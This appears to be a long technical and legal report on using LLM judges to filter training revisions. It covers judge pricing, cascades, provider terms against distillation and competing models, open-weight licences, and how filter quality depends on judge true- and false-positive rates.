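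Not every host offers the discount. Together AI, which serves open-weight models, bills most batch jobs at the normal rate. Batches are also too slow when the verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, because training can't wait hours for each one. For a one-time filter, batching shouldn't reduce accuracy, because the same model gives the verdicts.

Prompt caching lowers the price of input when many requests begin with the same text, because the provider stores the processed form of that text and reuses it. On GPT-6.2 Astra, reused input costs $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 input tokens in each call are instructions and criteria that never change. If almost every call reuses them, the input bill falls from $3,200 to $1,376, and the total from $6,400 to $4,576. The batch discount then halves the total to $2,288, or just under 6 cents per revision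 kept.

Caching works only on the beginning of a prompt, so the fixed instructions have to come before the answers. A developer who writes a new rubric for each prompt has much less text to reuse. But if the judge marks each criterion in a separate request, the answers are the repeated part, and the developer can put them first and the criterion last. The eesel AI guide also warns that a provider may process a prompt below the minimum length without caching it or reporting an error, so the lack of caching shows up only in the usage figures.

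Neither discount saves much when the judge writes long responses. Caching doesn't reduce the $3,200 output cost. Cutting the 400-token explanation to a ten-token verdict would save about $3,120, which is more than caching saves. A short explanation helps a developer see why the judge rejected a revision, so one option is to request explanations for only a sample of revisions.

### Cheaper judges and cascades

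The most expensive judge isn't always the most accurate. Li and colleagues tested 17 judges, and on 4,850 public judgments GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra at half the fee. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were also slightly more accurate than Astra. A developer who tests a few judges on labelled examples before choosing one may therefore save money without losing accuracy.

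JEV, from the company TypeSafe, was the cheapest hosted judge tested. It returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. At $0.042 per million input tokens, it could judge the whole example for about $17. It was 1.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 overall. The gap was small on ordinary chat and safety comparisons, but 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the answer.

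A *cascade* combines two judges to get most of the cheap one's savings and most of the costly one's accuracy. The cheap judge goes first, and the developer accepts its verdict if its confidence (the probability it gives to that verdict) is above a threshold. The other cases go to the costly judge. Li and colleagues set a threshold in advance and ran the cascade on 1,610 new pairs, with JEV first and GPT-6 second. It sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6. Compared with using GPT-6 alone, it cost 41% as much and was 0.9 points more accurate. At that rate, the bill for the frontier judge in the example would fall from $6,400 to about $2,600.

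How much a cascade saves depends on how hard the material is for the cheap judge.

| Test | Share sent to GPT-6 | Accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,610 held-out pairs | 31% | 0.9 points higher |
| JudgeBench (knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code) | 65% | 94% of JEV's 12-point gap closed |
| Two new sets of correctness questions | 74% | the same |

On the two new sets, the developer would save only about a quarter of GPT-6's fee. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, describes the extreme case in which the first judge is near chance on a task, so it sends 90 to 100% of the cases on to the next judge and the saving disappears. The survey also reports another cascade that cut costs by 70 to 80% while losing less than 2% in accuracy. Li and colleagues saw a similar saving on the easier RewardBench pairs, where their cascade cost 27% of GPT-6's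 fee.

A cascade is riskiest when the cheap judge is wrong and confident, because those mistakes never reach the second judge. JEV was 13.5 points less accurate than GPT-6 on pairs where the worse answer was written more elaborately, and its confidence was also less reliable on those pairs. A wrong verdict had lower confidence than a right one 76% of the time, compared with 84% when the two answers had matching styles (50% would be chance). Self-revisions are often longer and more elaborate than first answers, so a cascade might let through text like the padded kettle answer.

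Developers therefore need to test the threshold on their own prompts. Li and colleagues found that choosing the threshold that looked best on about 100 labelled examples carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Choosing it more cautiously, by the lower end of the margin of error, cut the risk to about 5%. At the human rates above, 100 labels would cost $250 to $375, much less than the cascade saves in the example.

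Rao and Callison-Burch were less successful in raising accuracy. They used JEV, Perplexity's similar Decider model and three cheap general-purpose models to mark 5,003 items against rubrics. The general-purpose models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the two small judges, but each small judge was significantly worse in at most six of 27 comparisons. When JEV was confident and wrong, the general-purpose models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their mistakes had been independent.

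That overlap limits what a second judge can add. Even with the best thresholds, chosen after seeing the answers, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. These results contradict Li and colleagues' less than they seem to, because the two sets of tasks differed. Many of the rubrics covered qualities such as how engaging a reply is, on which the judges agreed more with one another than with people, while Li and colleagues' harder pairs often had a correct answer that GPT-6 could work out. A cascade should save money for a developer filtering for tone, and may also improve accuracy for a developer filtering for correctness.

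Cascades can have more than two steps. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) sends summaries first to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then to a 70-billion-parameter one, and finally to GPT-oss-120B, moving to the next judge whenever one abstains. The rule for abstaining is designed to reach a chosen rate of agreement with people, and actual agreement stayed close to the target for targets between 70% and 95%. The smallest model handled most cases at low targets and fewer as the target rose. This method suits filtering because the developer can drop a revision if even the last judge abstains, though the training data then contains fewer borderline cases.

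Another option is to escalate when two cheap judges disagree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tried this on mathematics and science questions and matched the accuracy of a four-model panel with 2.1 to 3.4 calls per question instead of four. However, those models were answering questions, and answers are easier to compare than verdicts on advice.

### Training a small judge once

A developer who expects to filter many rounds of revisions can train a small reward model on a large judge's verdicts and then use it in place of the judge, though the judge's provider may forbid this in its contract. Collecting verdicts on 10,000 pairs in both orders takes 20,000 calls, which cost $640 with GPT-6.2 Astra at the example's prices, or $320 in a batch. Training on those pairs would add about $10 at the LoRA rate above.

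After that, each verdict costs very little because there are no output tokens. Many reward models score each text separately, which also removes the need to swap the order of the texts. A developer who filters only once saves about nine-tenths of the frontier bill before discounts. Each later round costs only as much as running a small model.

Some small trained judges are good enough for this. Perplexity's Decider, fine-tuned from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, costs $0.02 per million input tokens, or $8 for the whole example. It was significantly more accurate than the general-purpose models in eight of Rao and Callison-Burch's 27 comparisons and less accurate in five. A developer still can't assume that a small judge works because a similar one does. Li and colleagues report that the best of 21 open-weight models of this kind now match JEV, but two others they tried, from the Laya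 family, were close to chance on pairs of answers.

The Decider and JEV take written criteria with each request, so the developer can change the criteria without retraining. The two reward models in Li and colleagues' study used no rubric. Adding a principle to a judge like that, such as one about legal advice, requires new verdicts and another training run. The generator also changes as it learns, and its later revisions may differ from those the small judge was trained on. Sending a few hundred revisions from each round to the large judge, which costs $32 per 1,000 calls, would show whether the two judges' verdicts still match.

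### Costs that aren't on the invoice

A developer who rents a judge doesn't control how long it stays available or what it costs. Google Cloud ended a promotion on Gemini 4 Argon on 30 November 2026, so the example would have cost $1,600 that day and $3,200 the next. Anthropic lists notices that Claude Fable 5 became unavailable and later returned. Remote OpenClaw's *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026), a blog post from June, describes the suspension as worldwide. A developer halfway through filtering with that model would have had to wait or switch judges.

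A new judge may accept different revisions at the same threshold, so the developer has to repeat the checks against human labels. An old run may also be impossible to repeat. Rao and Callison-Burch called their models by undated names, which a provider can later attach to a different version, and they could not reduce the randomness in GPT-5.6 Luna's answers. A fine-tuned judge hosted by a provider can also become unavailable. OpenAI, for example, keeps customers' fine-tuned models available only until it retires the underlying models. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, note that a chosen judge can be out of date within months, and recommend a repeatable procedure for choosing one. Saving every verdict with its prompt at least preserves a record of what the filter did. If the judge is a downloaded open-weight model, the developer can also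 rerun the job later.

**Rate limits.** Providers cap how fast customers can send requests. Perplexity allowed Rao and Callison-Burch ten requests a second. At that rate, the example's 200,000 calls would take about five and a half hours. Retries make delays less predictable. In Li and colleagues' tests, the slowest 5% of calls to one Qwen model took 23 seconds or more, partly because the host had rejected requests. A delay of hours hardly matters for a filter that runs once, but in reinforcement learning it can leave expensive training hardware idle.

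**Refusals and substitutions.** Safety training data is full of prompts that hosted models avoid, and a judge has to read them to decide whether a revision handles them well. Anthropic's safeguards send many Claude Fable 5.2 requests about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, so a developer using it as a judge may get a weaker judge for the most dangerous topics. Finout, a company that tracks cloud spending, reports that the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the share would probably be much higher in a dataset built from harmful prompts.

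Outright refusals by the judge can also bias the data. If the filtering software treats a missing verdict as a rejection, it removes good revisions on the topics that safety training is meant to cover. A developer can avoid this by counting missing verdicts separately and sending those cases to another judge. Anthropic also lets security and life-sciences teams apply for adjusted safeguards.

**Private data.** If the judge runs on another company's servers, that company receives the user's prompt and the generator's answers. How it handles them depends on the product and sometimes on the price. Google uses content from the free tier of its Gemini service to improve its products, but not content from the paid tier. Anthropic keeps Fable prompts and answers for 30 days by default to monitor safety, though some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Keeping the processing in the United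 States costs 10% more with Anthropic and 25% more with Together AI.

For medical records or other confidential material, a local judge may be the only practical choice. DeShong and colleagues compared three local judges with two hosted ones on answers from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, Qwen3.8-27B's rankings agreed with the hosted judges' about as well as those two agreed with each other. No dental expert had graded the answers, so the judges may have made the same mistakes. But a developer who would have trusted the hosted judges on this material could have gotten similar rankings from the local one without sending anything outside the institution.

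## What provider terms allow a judge's verdicts to be used for

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI, the SpaceX company that now sells xAI's Grok models, all restrict how customers may use their services to train other models. The restrictions apply most clearly to distillation, where one model trains on text that another wrote. Most of the clauses also cover filtering, even though the generator trains on its own revisions and the judge only decides which ones to keep. They cover using a service or its output to *develop* a model, and choosing training data by a judge's verdicts is part of developing one. Whether a filter breaks a provider's terms therefore depends mostly on whether the generator competes with that provider, and none of the four companies fully defines "compete".

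### What each company forbids

Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API accept its Services Agreement, under which they own the output but may not use it to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". OpenAI defines output as anything the service produces from the customer's input, so even a one-letter verdict counts.

The "Permitted Exception" in OpenAI's agreement covers two uses. A customer may use output to develop a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute the model or sell access to it. A customer may also use output to fine-tune OpenAI's models through OpenAI's services.

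These rules have been stable. OpenAI's earlier Business Terms contained the same ban and exceptions, as does its agreement for US government customers, which the General Services Administration approved in April 2026. The current business agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 and still had that date in October, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, override the agreement where the two conflict, but they don't change the ban or its exceptions.

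OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover personal ChatGPT accounts, are stricter. They contain the ban without the exceptions and also forbid extracting output automatically. A developer who automated a filter through a personal subscription would break these terms regardless of what the generator was for.

Anthropic's Commercial Terms forbid customers from using the services to build "a competing product or service", which includes training competing models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. They also forbid helping anyone else to do so. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* reproduces the clause and lists the terms as in effect since June 2025.

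According to Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, customers may, for example, train specialised classifiers and tools for summarising, searching or extracting information. They may not train general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation, or use outputs "as training targets".

The page is not entirely consistent. It first requires written permission to train or develop any AI model, but later allows customers to train models that don't compete. The ban on training targets, the text or labels that a model learns to reproduce, also seems to conflict with Anthropic's list of permitted uses. That list includes sentiment tools, and a sentiment classifier trained on Claude's labels learns to reproduce them. The ban probably applies only to competing models, since it appears in a list that begins with them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also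 exempt customers who tune Claude through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) forbid using the service to develop models that compete with it, such as models that compete with the Gemini API or Google AI Studio. Google has since issued a version dated 23 March 2026, which still bans developing competing models, according to the automated summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*. Google makes no exception for classifiers, but the ban only covers classifiers that compete with the service.

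Google's customers also may not copy any component of the service. In the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), this rule covered only the underlying models. The current, wider wording could matter to a developer who trains a small judge to imitate Gemini's verdicts, although a pattern of verdicts is probably not a "component".

SpaceXSI has the strictest rule. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, business customers may not use output to train any AI system, whether or not it competes with Grok, unless their order form expressly permits it. A separate SpaceXSI acceptable use policy (2026) forbids distilling the service's outputs or using the service to develop competing products, "whether directly or indirectly".

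### What counts as competing

Suppose a housing charity trains a small model to answer tenants' questions, filters the model's revisions with a hosted judge, and offers the model free on its website. It barely competes with ChatGPT commercially, because hardly anyone would cancel a subscription over it. But ChatGPT can also advise a tenant about a broken boiler, so the two do some of the same tasks. OpenAI's agreement doesn't make clear whether competing means taking customers or doing the same tasks.

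Anthropic's help page sorts models by type. The charity's model writes free text, as a chatbot does, but only about housing. Anthropic would probably allow such a narrow advice model because it allows summarisation tools, which also write text, but the page doesn't settle this. The charity's case is strongest with Google, whose two examples are both tools for developers. With SpaceXSI, the charity would need permission in any case.

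A model may count as a competitor even if it is only used in-house. For example, a bank might train an assistant for its staff so that it can stop paying for API calls. The bank doesn't sell the assistant, but the provider loses a customer. OpenAI's exception for classifiers that customers keep to themselves suggests that private models can count as competitors, since otherwise the exception would be unnecessary. This isn't conclusive, because lawyers often write exceptions only to remove doubt.

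None of these clauses exempts academic research. A model used only for a paper's experiments hardly competes with anything, but the case is less clear if the researchers release its weights, because anyone can then run it as a service. The model's ability probably matters too. An 8-billion-parameter model like the one Bell and colleagues trained with a GPT judge is unlikely to draw many customers away from GPT-6.2 Astra.

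A developer who can't tell whether a generator competes can ask the provider. Anthropic's clause allows for express approval, and SpaceXSI can grant permission in an order form. In OpenAI's agreement, an order form takes priority over the general terms, so a negotiated order form could permit a use that the general terms forbid. A large customer is more likely to get one than a charity or a doctoral student.

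### Applying the clauses to four uses

The table shows when each provider's terms allow each use of the judge's output. "No competition" means the resulting model must not compete with the provider.

| Use of the judge's output | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding revisions | No competition | No competition | No competition | Probably needs permission |
| Labelling preference pairs or giving rewards | No competition | No competition | No competition | Needs permission |
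| Training on the judge's written critiques | No competition | No competition, and less certain | No competition | Needs permission |
| Training a classifier that then does the filtering | Allowed if private | No competition | No competition | Needs permission |

A developer who uses the judge only to discard revisions could argue that this doesn't use the judge's output to develop the generator, because none of the judge's text enters the training data and every revision in it was written before the judge read it. But the verdicts determine what the generator learns, and the developer pays for them to get a better model. OpenAI's phrase "use Output to develop" clearly covers that, as does Anthropic's ban on using its services to build a competitor. The argument is slightly stronger under SpaceXSI's business terms, which refer to using output to "train" a system, but a developer whose generator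 competes with Grok would still break the company's acceptable use policy.

When a judge's verdicts are used to build preference pairs or rewards, they become part of the training calculation, so the developer can no longer argue that the judge's output stays outside training. It is still unclear whether a score is a "training target" in Anthropic's sense, because the generator learns to write answers that score well, not to write the score itself. A reward model trained on the same scores does learn to reproduce them. If the generator competes with Claude, it doesn't matter whether the score counts as a training target.

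Judges often explain their verdicts, and a developer might want the generator to learn from these written critiques. Training the generator on the critiques word for word is ordinary distillation, with the critiques as training targets. If Anthropic's ban on training targets applies to every model, a developer who did this would break it even if the generator were harmless and specialised.

The case is less clear when the generator uses the judge's critique to rewrite its answer and is trained only on the rewrite, because information from the judge can still get into the training data. In the unpaid rent example, the critique might include the fact that the landlord could evict the tenant, and the generator would then add that warning to its answer. A developer who wants to stay further from distillation can ask the judge for a verdict without a critique, which also costs less.

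OpenAI's terms are clearest on training a classifier to do the filtering. Under an exception in those terms, a developer may collect verdicts from a GPT model, train a small pass-or-fail classifier on them and use it privately. A reward model probably qualifies too, since it ranks texts, but a small judge that writes explanations fits the exception less well. If the developer publishes the classifier, the exception no longer applies, and the developer has to show that the classifier doesn't compete with OpenAI's products.

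The exception covers developing the classifier, but OpenAI doesn't state what the developer may then do with it. This matters only if the classifier filters revisions for a competing model, such as a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT. The classifier's verdicts don't come from OpenAI's service, so they aren't output as the agreement defines it, and the developer could argue that the ban doesn't cover them. But the developer used OpenAI's output to build a tool solely to improve a competitor. An arbitrator might well reject the argument, because accepting it would let anyone avoid the ban by adding one training step.

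OpenAI's other exception is the broadest. If the generator is an OpenAI model that the developer tunes through OpenAI's service, the developer may use an OpenAI judge in all four ways. But the judge and the generator are then related models, so this arrangement, though contractually the safest, may remove little of the bias that the external judge was supposed to remove. Claude would be a more independent judge of a tuned GPT model, but Anthropic's restrictions would then apply to the result.

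### The distillation disputes of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly extracting Claude's abilities to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges in total through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges, at more than 150,000. Anthropic says DeepSeek's aims included rubric-based grading that made Claude act as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

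Anthropic's objection to a competitor taking Claude's grades as well as its answers is the best evidence of how a provider views verdicts. A developer can't assume that a judge's output is exempt because it contains no text for the generator to copy. The competitor used the grades as rewards, and Anthropic didn't mention filtering, but it would probably also object to a competitor using them to choose training data.

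The case is much less informative about ordinary customers. DeepSeek would have broken Anthropic's rules whatever it asked Claude to do, because the accounts were fraudulent and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. DeepSeek also clearly competes with Anthropic, so the case doesn't show what counts as competing in less obvious cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges involved grading, and the published account of the evidence is its own. Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method in general, and notes that leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

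An honest customer's filtering job could still attract the provider's attention, because it has all the signs Anthropic describes as typical of a distillation attack: very high volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is valuable for training. The job priced in the previous section makes 200,000 calls with the same instructions, more than the minimum Anthropic reports for DeepSeek's whole campaign. A single account in the customer's real name looks very different from a network of false ones, but a developer planning a job of that size might still tell the provider beforehand.

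US agencies issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A, in September 2026, but it doesn't change what a customer's contract allows. Disputes also arise between American companies, not just between American and Chinese ones. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) describes allegations that xAI trained a coding system on Claude's output after Anthropic cut off its access in January. If they are true, xAI used Claude in a way that xAI's own terms now forbid customers to use Grok. The allegations concern answers and code used as training examples, not a judge's verdicts.

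### Whether a provider could enforce the ban

A provider that wants to limit how its judge's verdicts are used would have to rely on its contract, because copyright gives it little help. OpenAI assigns any rights it has in the output to the customer, so it has no copyright in a verdict to enforce. A verdict probably has no copyright in the US anyway, because the law requires a human author, and a score or a single letter would be too short to protect even if a person had written it. Anthropic may have kept slightly more, since under its *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* for schools, the transfer of rights depends on the customer complying with the terms.

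A contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a university filters a set of revisions with a GPT judge and publishes the result, a company that downloads the set and trains on it has made no promise to OpenAI. The university may still be in breach of its own contract, particularly if the judge was an Anthropic model, because Anthropic's customers also promise not to support anyone else's attempt to build a competitor.

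The provider also needs evidence to enforce its terms. It can see that a customer sends thousands of pairs of answers for grading, but it can't see what the customer does with the grades, so a company can use them to filter training data without the provider finding out. Academic researchers are much easier to identify because they describe their judge and training method in their papers, even though their models are usually the least likely to compete with the provider's.

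OpenAI may limit or suspend a customer's access for any breach, normally after trying to notify them. If a company uses the same account for its product, a suspension would stop both the product and the filter, which could cost more than the filter itself. OpenAI can also end the agreement if the customer doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days of written notice. SpaceXSI usually allows at least two business days to fix a problem before it suspends a customer, but it can block particular requests without notice.

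OpenAI would seek damages through arbitration. The agreement normally excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, but not when a customer breaks the restrictions on use, which include the ban on competing models. OpenAI could therefore claim the profits it lost to a competitor. A separate clause limits the total to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a developer who ran the example filter at list prices and bought nothing else would owe at most $6,400.

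That limit does not apply if the customer acted with gross negligence or willful misconduct. OpenAI would presumably argue that a developer who knew the rule and trained a competing model anyway had acted willfully. The limit therefore mainly protects those who misjudged an unclear case, such as the housing charity. OpenAI may also seek a court order to stop unauthorised use of its services. The agreement does not specifically require a customer to delete a model trained in breach of it.

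SpaceXSI's terms are harsher in one respect, because the limit on damages doesn't apply when a customer breaks the acceptable use policy. A customer who develops a competing model could therefore owe more than a year's fees even without willful misconduct, although SpaceXSI could recover lost profits only in cases of gross negligence, fraud or willful misconduct. Texas law governs the contract, and claims go to courts in Wichita County. The school version of Anthropic's terms is milder, excluding lost profits and limiting damages to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater, with an exception for claims that involve third parties.

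OpenAI's agreement also leaves unclear how long the ban lasts. A developer might save verdicts, close the account, and train a model on them a year later. The agreement lists the clauses that continue after it ends, and the restrictions on use aren't among them. OpenAI's earlier Business Terms instead preserved any clause that by its nature should continue, as SpaceXSI's terms do now. A developer could argue from the omission that the ban ends with the account, but shouldn't plan a project around winning that argument. OpenAI could reply that the customer received the output on condition of not using it this way, and that ending the agreement doesn't cancel existing obligations.

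Critics call the bans inconsistent. AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, much of it without permission, and defended this as fair use, yet forbid others to learn from what those models write. The companies also say that customers own the output, but restrict how customers may use it.

Anthropic's help page gives two reasons for this restriction: models trained on Claude's output don't inherit its safeguards, and customers who train competitors take advantage of Anthropic's investment. The safety argument is weak for filtering, since a developer who uses Claude to reject harmful revisions makes the generator safer. The investment argument is stronger, because Anthropic spent money partly to give Claude good judgment, though the customer does pay for each verdict.

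The charge of inconsistency is a fair criticism of policy but unlikely to work as a defence, because a customer who agreed not to train a competitor usually can't escape that promise by showing that the provider behaved badly towards someone else. A challenge under competition law is more plausible. ConductAtlas notes that general contract law governs these clauses in the United States and that limits on competitive use may raise antitrust questions. Finding out whether such a challenge would succeed would take a developer a lot of time and money, and switching to a judge without the restriction is much cheaper.

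### Licences for open-weight judges

A developer who downloads an open-weight judge is bound by the model's licence rather than a service contract. MIT and Apache 2.0, the most permissive licences in common use, let people use the software commercially if they keep certain notices when they redistribute it, and neither restricts what they do with its output. OpenAI released GPT-oss-120B under Apache 2.0, so a developer who runs it on their own hardware may use its verdicts in all four ways, even to train a competitor to ChatGPT. The Services Agreement doesn't apply, because the developer isn't using OpenAI's service. If another company hosts the model, that company's terms also apply.

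Some licences require credit. Moonshot's modified MIT licence for Kimi K2, for example, requires commercial products to display the model's name if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. This requirement affects few developers.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets developers use the model's output to train or improve another AI model, but if they distribute that model, its name must start with "Llama". The wording is broad enough to include filtering, so a developer who used a Llama judge to filter revisions from a Mistral model would have to release the resulting model under a name beginning with "Llama", even though it contained no Llama weights or text written by Llama. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 3.1 must also ask for separate permission.

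Google's terms for Gemma 3 treat a model as a derivative of Gemma if a developer trains it on Gemma's output to make it perform similarly. Anyone who distributes a derivative has to pass on Google's rules about prohibited uses. A generator trained on Gemma's critiques could count as a derivative, but one trained on its own revisions probably wouldn't, since the filter is meant to improve its answers, not to make it resemble Gemma. A small classifier trained to reproduce Gemma's verdicts is harder to rule out.

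A developer who can download a model's weights may still be barred from using its output for training. xAI's licence for Grok 2 forbids using the model or its output to "train, create, or improve" any other foundational, large language or general-purpose model, whether or not that model is a competitor. The word "improve" makes it hard to argue that filtering falls outside the ban. The licence allows research, but the ban has no exception for it, so an academic may study Grok 2 but may not use it to filter another language model's revisions.

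Licences can also change between versions of the same model. Meta's Llama 3 licence prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models, and three months later the Llama 3.1 licence replaced that ban with the rule about names. A developer should check the licence for the exact version used and save a copy with the verdicts.

In 2026, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had trained its models on Claude's output. A developer who downloads one of Moonshot's Kimi models is subject to Moonshot's licence and does not enter an agreement with Anthropic by doing so. But if the allegation is true, a Kimi judge may have learned some of Claude's preferences, which would make it less independent of a generator that also learned from Claude. Using a judge with a permissive licence removes most of the contractual risk, provided the judge is capable enough to assess the generator's revisions.

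## What happens when the judge is weaker than the generator

The developer of a small model can choose among many judges more capable than the generator, but the developer of a leading model may find none, because the few models of similar ability belong to competitors whose terms restrict this use. That leaves open-weight models and the developer's own older or smaller models, which are from the same family as the generator.

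*Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested judges on Hard2Verify, a benchmark for finding errors in difficult mathematical reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a combined score of 83.9 out of 100. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 69.4, and others scored as low as about 50. Some hosted judges also missed many errors. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was right 82% of the time when it reported an error, but it missed 37.5% of the real errors.

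A stronger generator makes the judge's job harder because its remaining mistakes are subtle. A weak model might tell a tenant with a broken boiler to stop paying rent and never mention eviction. A strong model might warn about eviction and recommend writing to the landlord, but give the wrong notice period. Most judges can catch the missing eviction warning, but catching the wrong notice period requires knowledge of the law.

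### The arithmetic of a filter

Three numbers determine how much a filter improves the training data. Let *b* be the share of revisions that are good, *t* the share of good revisions that the judge accepts (its true-positive rate), and *f* the share of bad revisions that it accepts (its false-positive rate). Then

> good share among those kept = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Suppose 600 of 1,000 revisions are good, so b = 0.6. A judge with t = 0.8 and f = 0.3 keeps 480 good revisions and 120 bad ones, so 80% of the training data is good. A weaker judge with t = 0.6 and f = 0.5 keeps 360 good revisions and 200 bad ones, so only 64% is good. The weaker judge discards 240 good revisions (40%) and raises the good share by four points over unfiltered data.

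The revisions start at odds of 1.5 good ones for each bad one, and the filter multiplies those odds by t/f. The better judge multiplies them by 2.67, which gives 4 to 1, and the weaker judge by 1.2, which gives 1.8 to 1. If t = f, the multiplier is 1 and the good share stays at b, so the filter does no better than discarding the same number of revisions at random, which is free. If t is below f, the filter makes the data worse.

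Real judges sometimes come close to this. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges decided whether an AI agent had completed its task in each of 62 runs, about ten of which had succeeded. A generic judge classified 73% of the runs correctly. Going by its published scores, it accepted two of the ten successes and nine of the 52 failures, so t was 0.20 and f was 0.17. Of the runs it accepted, 18% were successes, compared with 16% of all runs. A judge that saw four worked examples first accepted three successes and 17 failures, so only 15% of its accepted runs were successes, slightly worse than with no filter. Ten successes are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but neither judge would have been much use as a filter.

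### Why accuracy is a poor guide

The generic judge got 73% right mainly by rejecting failures, which made up most of the sample. Accuracy counts wrong rejections and wrong acceptances equally, although wrong acceptances do more harm in filtering.

Pombal and colleagues published enough counts to estimate both rates for their judges on LiveCodeBench, where about 73% of the test results were passes. The table treats each verdict as if it were on a revision, and its last three columns are calculated from those counts.

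| Judge | Correct verdicts | Good accepted (t) | Bad accepted (f) | Good share among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 97% | 3% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 96% | 18% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 93% | 66% | 79% |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 54% | 6% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 30% | 11% | 88% |

Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 4B are the least accurate judges in the table, yet both would produce much cleaner data than Llama 4 Scout because they reject most of the revisions they rate as doubtful. They also discard good results, 70% of them in Gemma's case, but a developer who can easily generate more revisions may accept that. If only weak judges are available, a strict one is usually the better choice.

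Some weak judges are strict without special instructions. *FormalScience* (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model each judge whether models had correctly translated scientific statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Some of the translations were self-revisions. In over 95% of the judges' disagreements about translations by the two strongest generators, the Qwen model rejected the translation and GPT-4.1-mini accepted it. When the Qwen model accepted a translation by GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini agreed 91 to 100% of the time. However, GPT-4.1-mini may itself have been too generous, so its agreement doesn't show that the translations were correct.

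Changing the prompt can make a judge stricter without making it a better filter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro made 23 mistakes on one set of items with a basic prompt and 76 with a long one. The paper's leniency figures appear to be the share of mistakes in which the judge was too generous. On that reading, generous mistakes rose only from 19 to 22, while wrong rejections rose from 4 to 54. With the basic prompt, Gemini 3.7 Flash also made 76 mistakes, but about 74 were generous. It had the same accuracy as DeepSeek with the long prompt, 93.7%, but the two judges would have produced very different training data.

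### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

Pombal and colleagues found evidence that a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch. They measured how hard each program was to judge by averaging the 12 judges' accuracy on it. Of the tests that GPT-5's programs failed, 65.3% came from programs on which the judges were right less than 70% of the time. For Gemma 3 4B, the weakest generator, the figure was 19.0%. The trend across the 12 models was clear but uneven. For example, Qwen3 235B wrote better code than the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family, but a smaller share of its failures came from these hard-to-judge programs.

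A filter therefore helps a strong generator less, for two reasons. First, GPT-5's programs already passed 94.2% of their tests, so few bad results are left to remove. With the rates in the table, Llama 4 Scout would raise the good share only to 95.8%, while discarding 7% of the good results. Second, Scout's f is likely to be higher on GPT-5's failures than on the average model's. If it reached 0.93, the filter would not raise the good share at all.

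*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. To build the pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because one model wrote both answers, judges couldn't rely on differences in style between models, and the task resembles comparing a revision with its first draft.

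Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and inconsistent choices counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt and 57% with a more elaborate one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%. Tan and colleagues compare these scores with 50% for random guessing, but a judge that guessed independently in each order would score about 25%. A judge with a consistent preference unrelated to correctness would score about 50%.

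Those scores are now out of date. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), GPT-oss-120B scored 93.3% on the benchmark with a method that adapts the rubric to each pair. But the pairs are still GPT-4o's answers from 2024, so a high score shows that a current judge can assess an old generator but is weak evidence of how well it would assess a current one.

Tan and colleagues also built 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model, and all five judges they tested did worse on these pairs.

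| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% |

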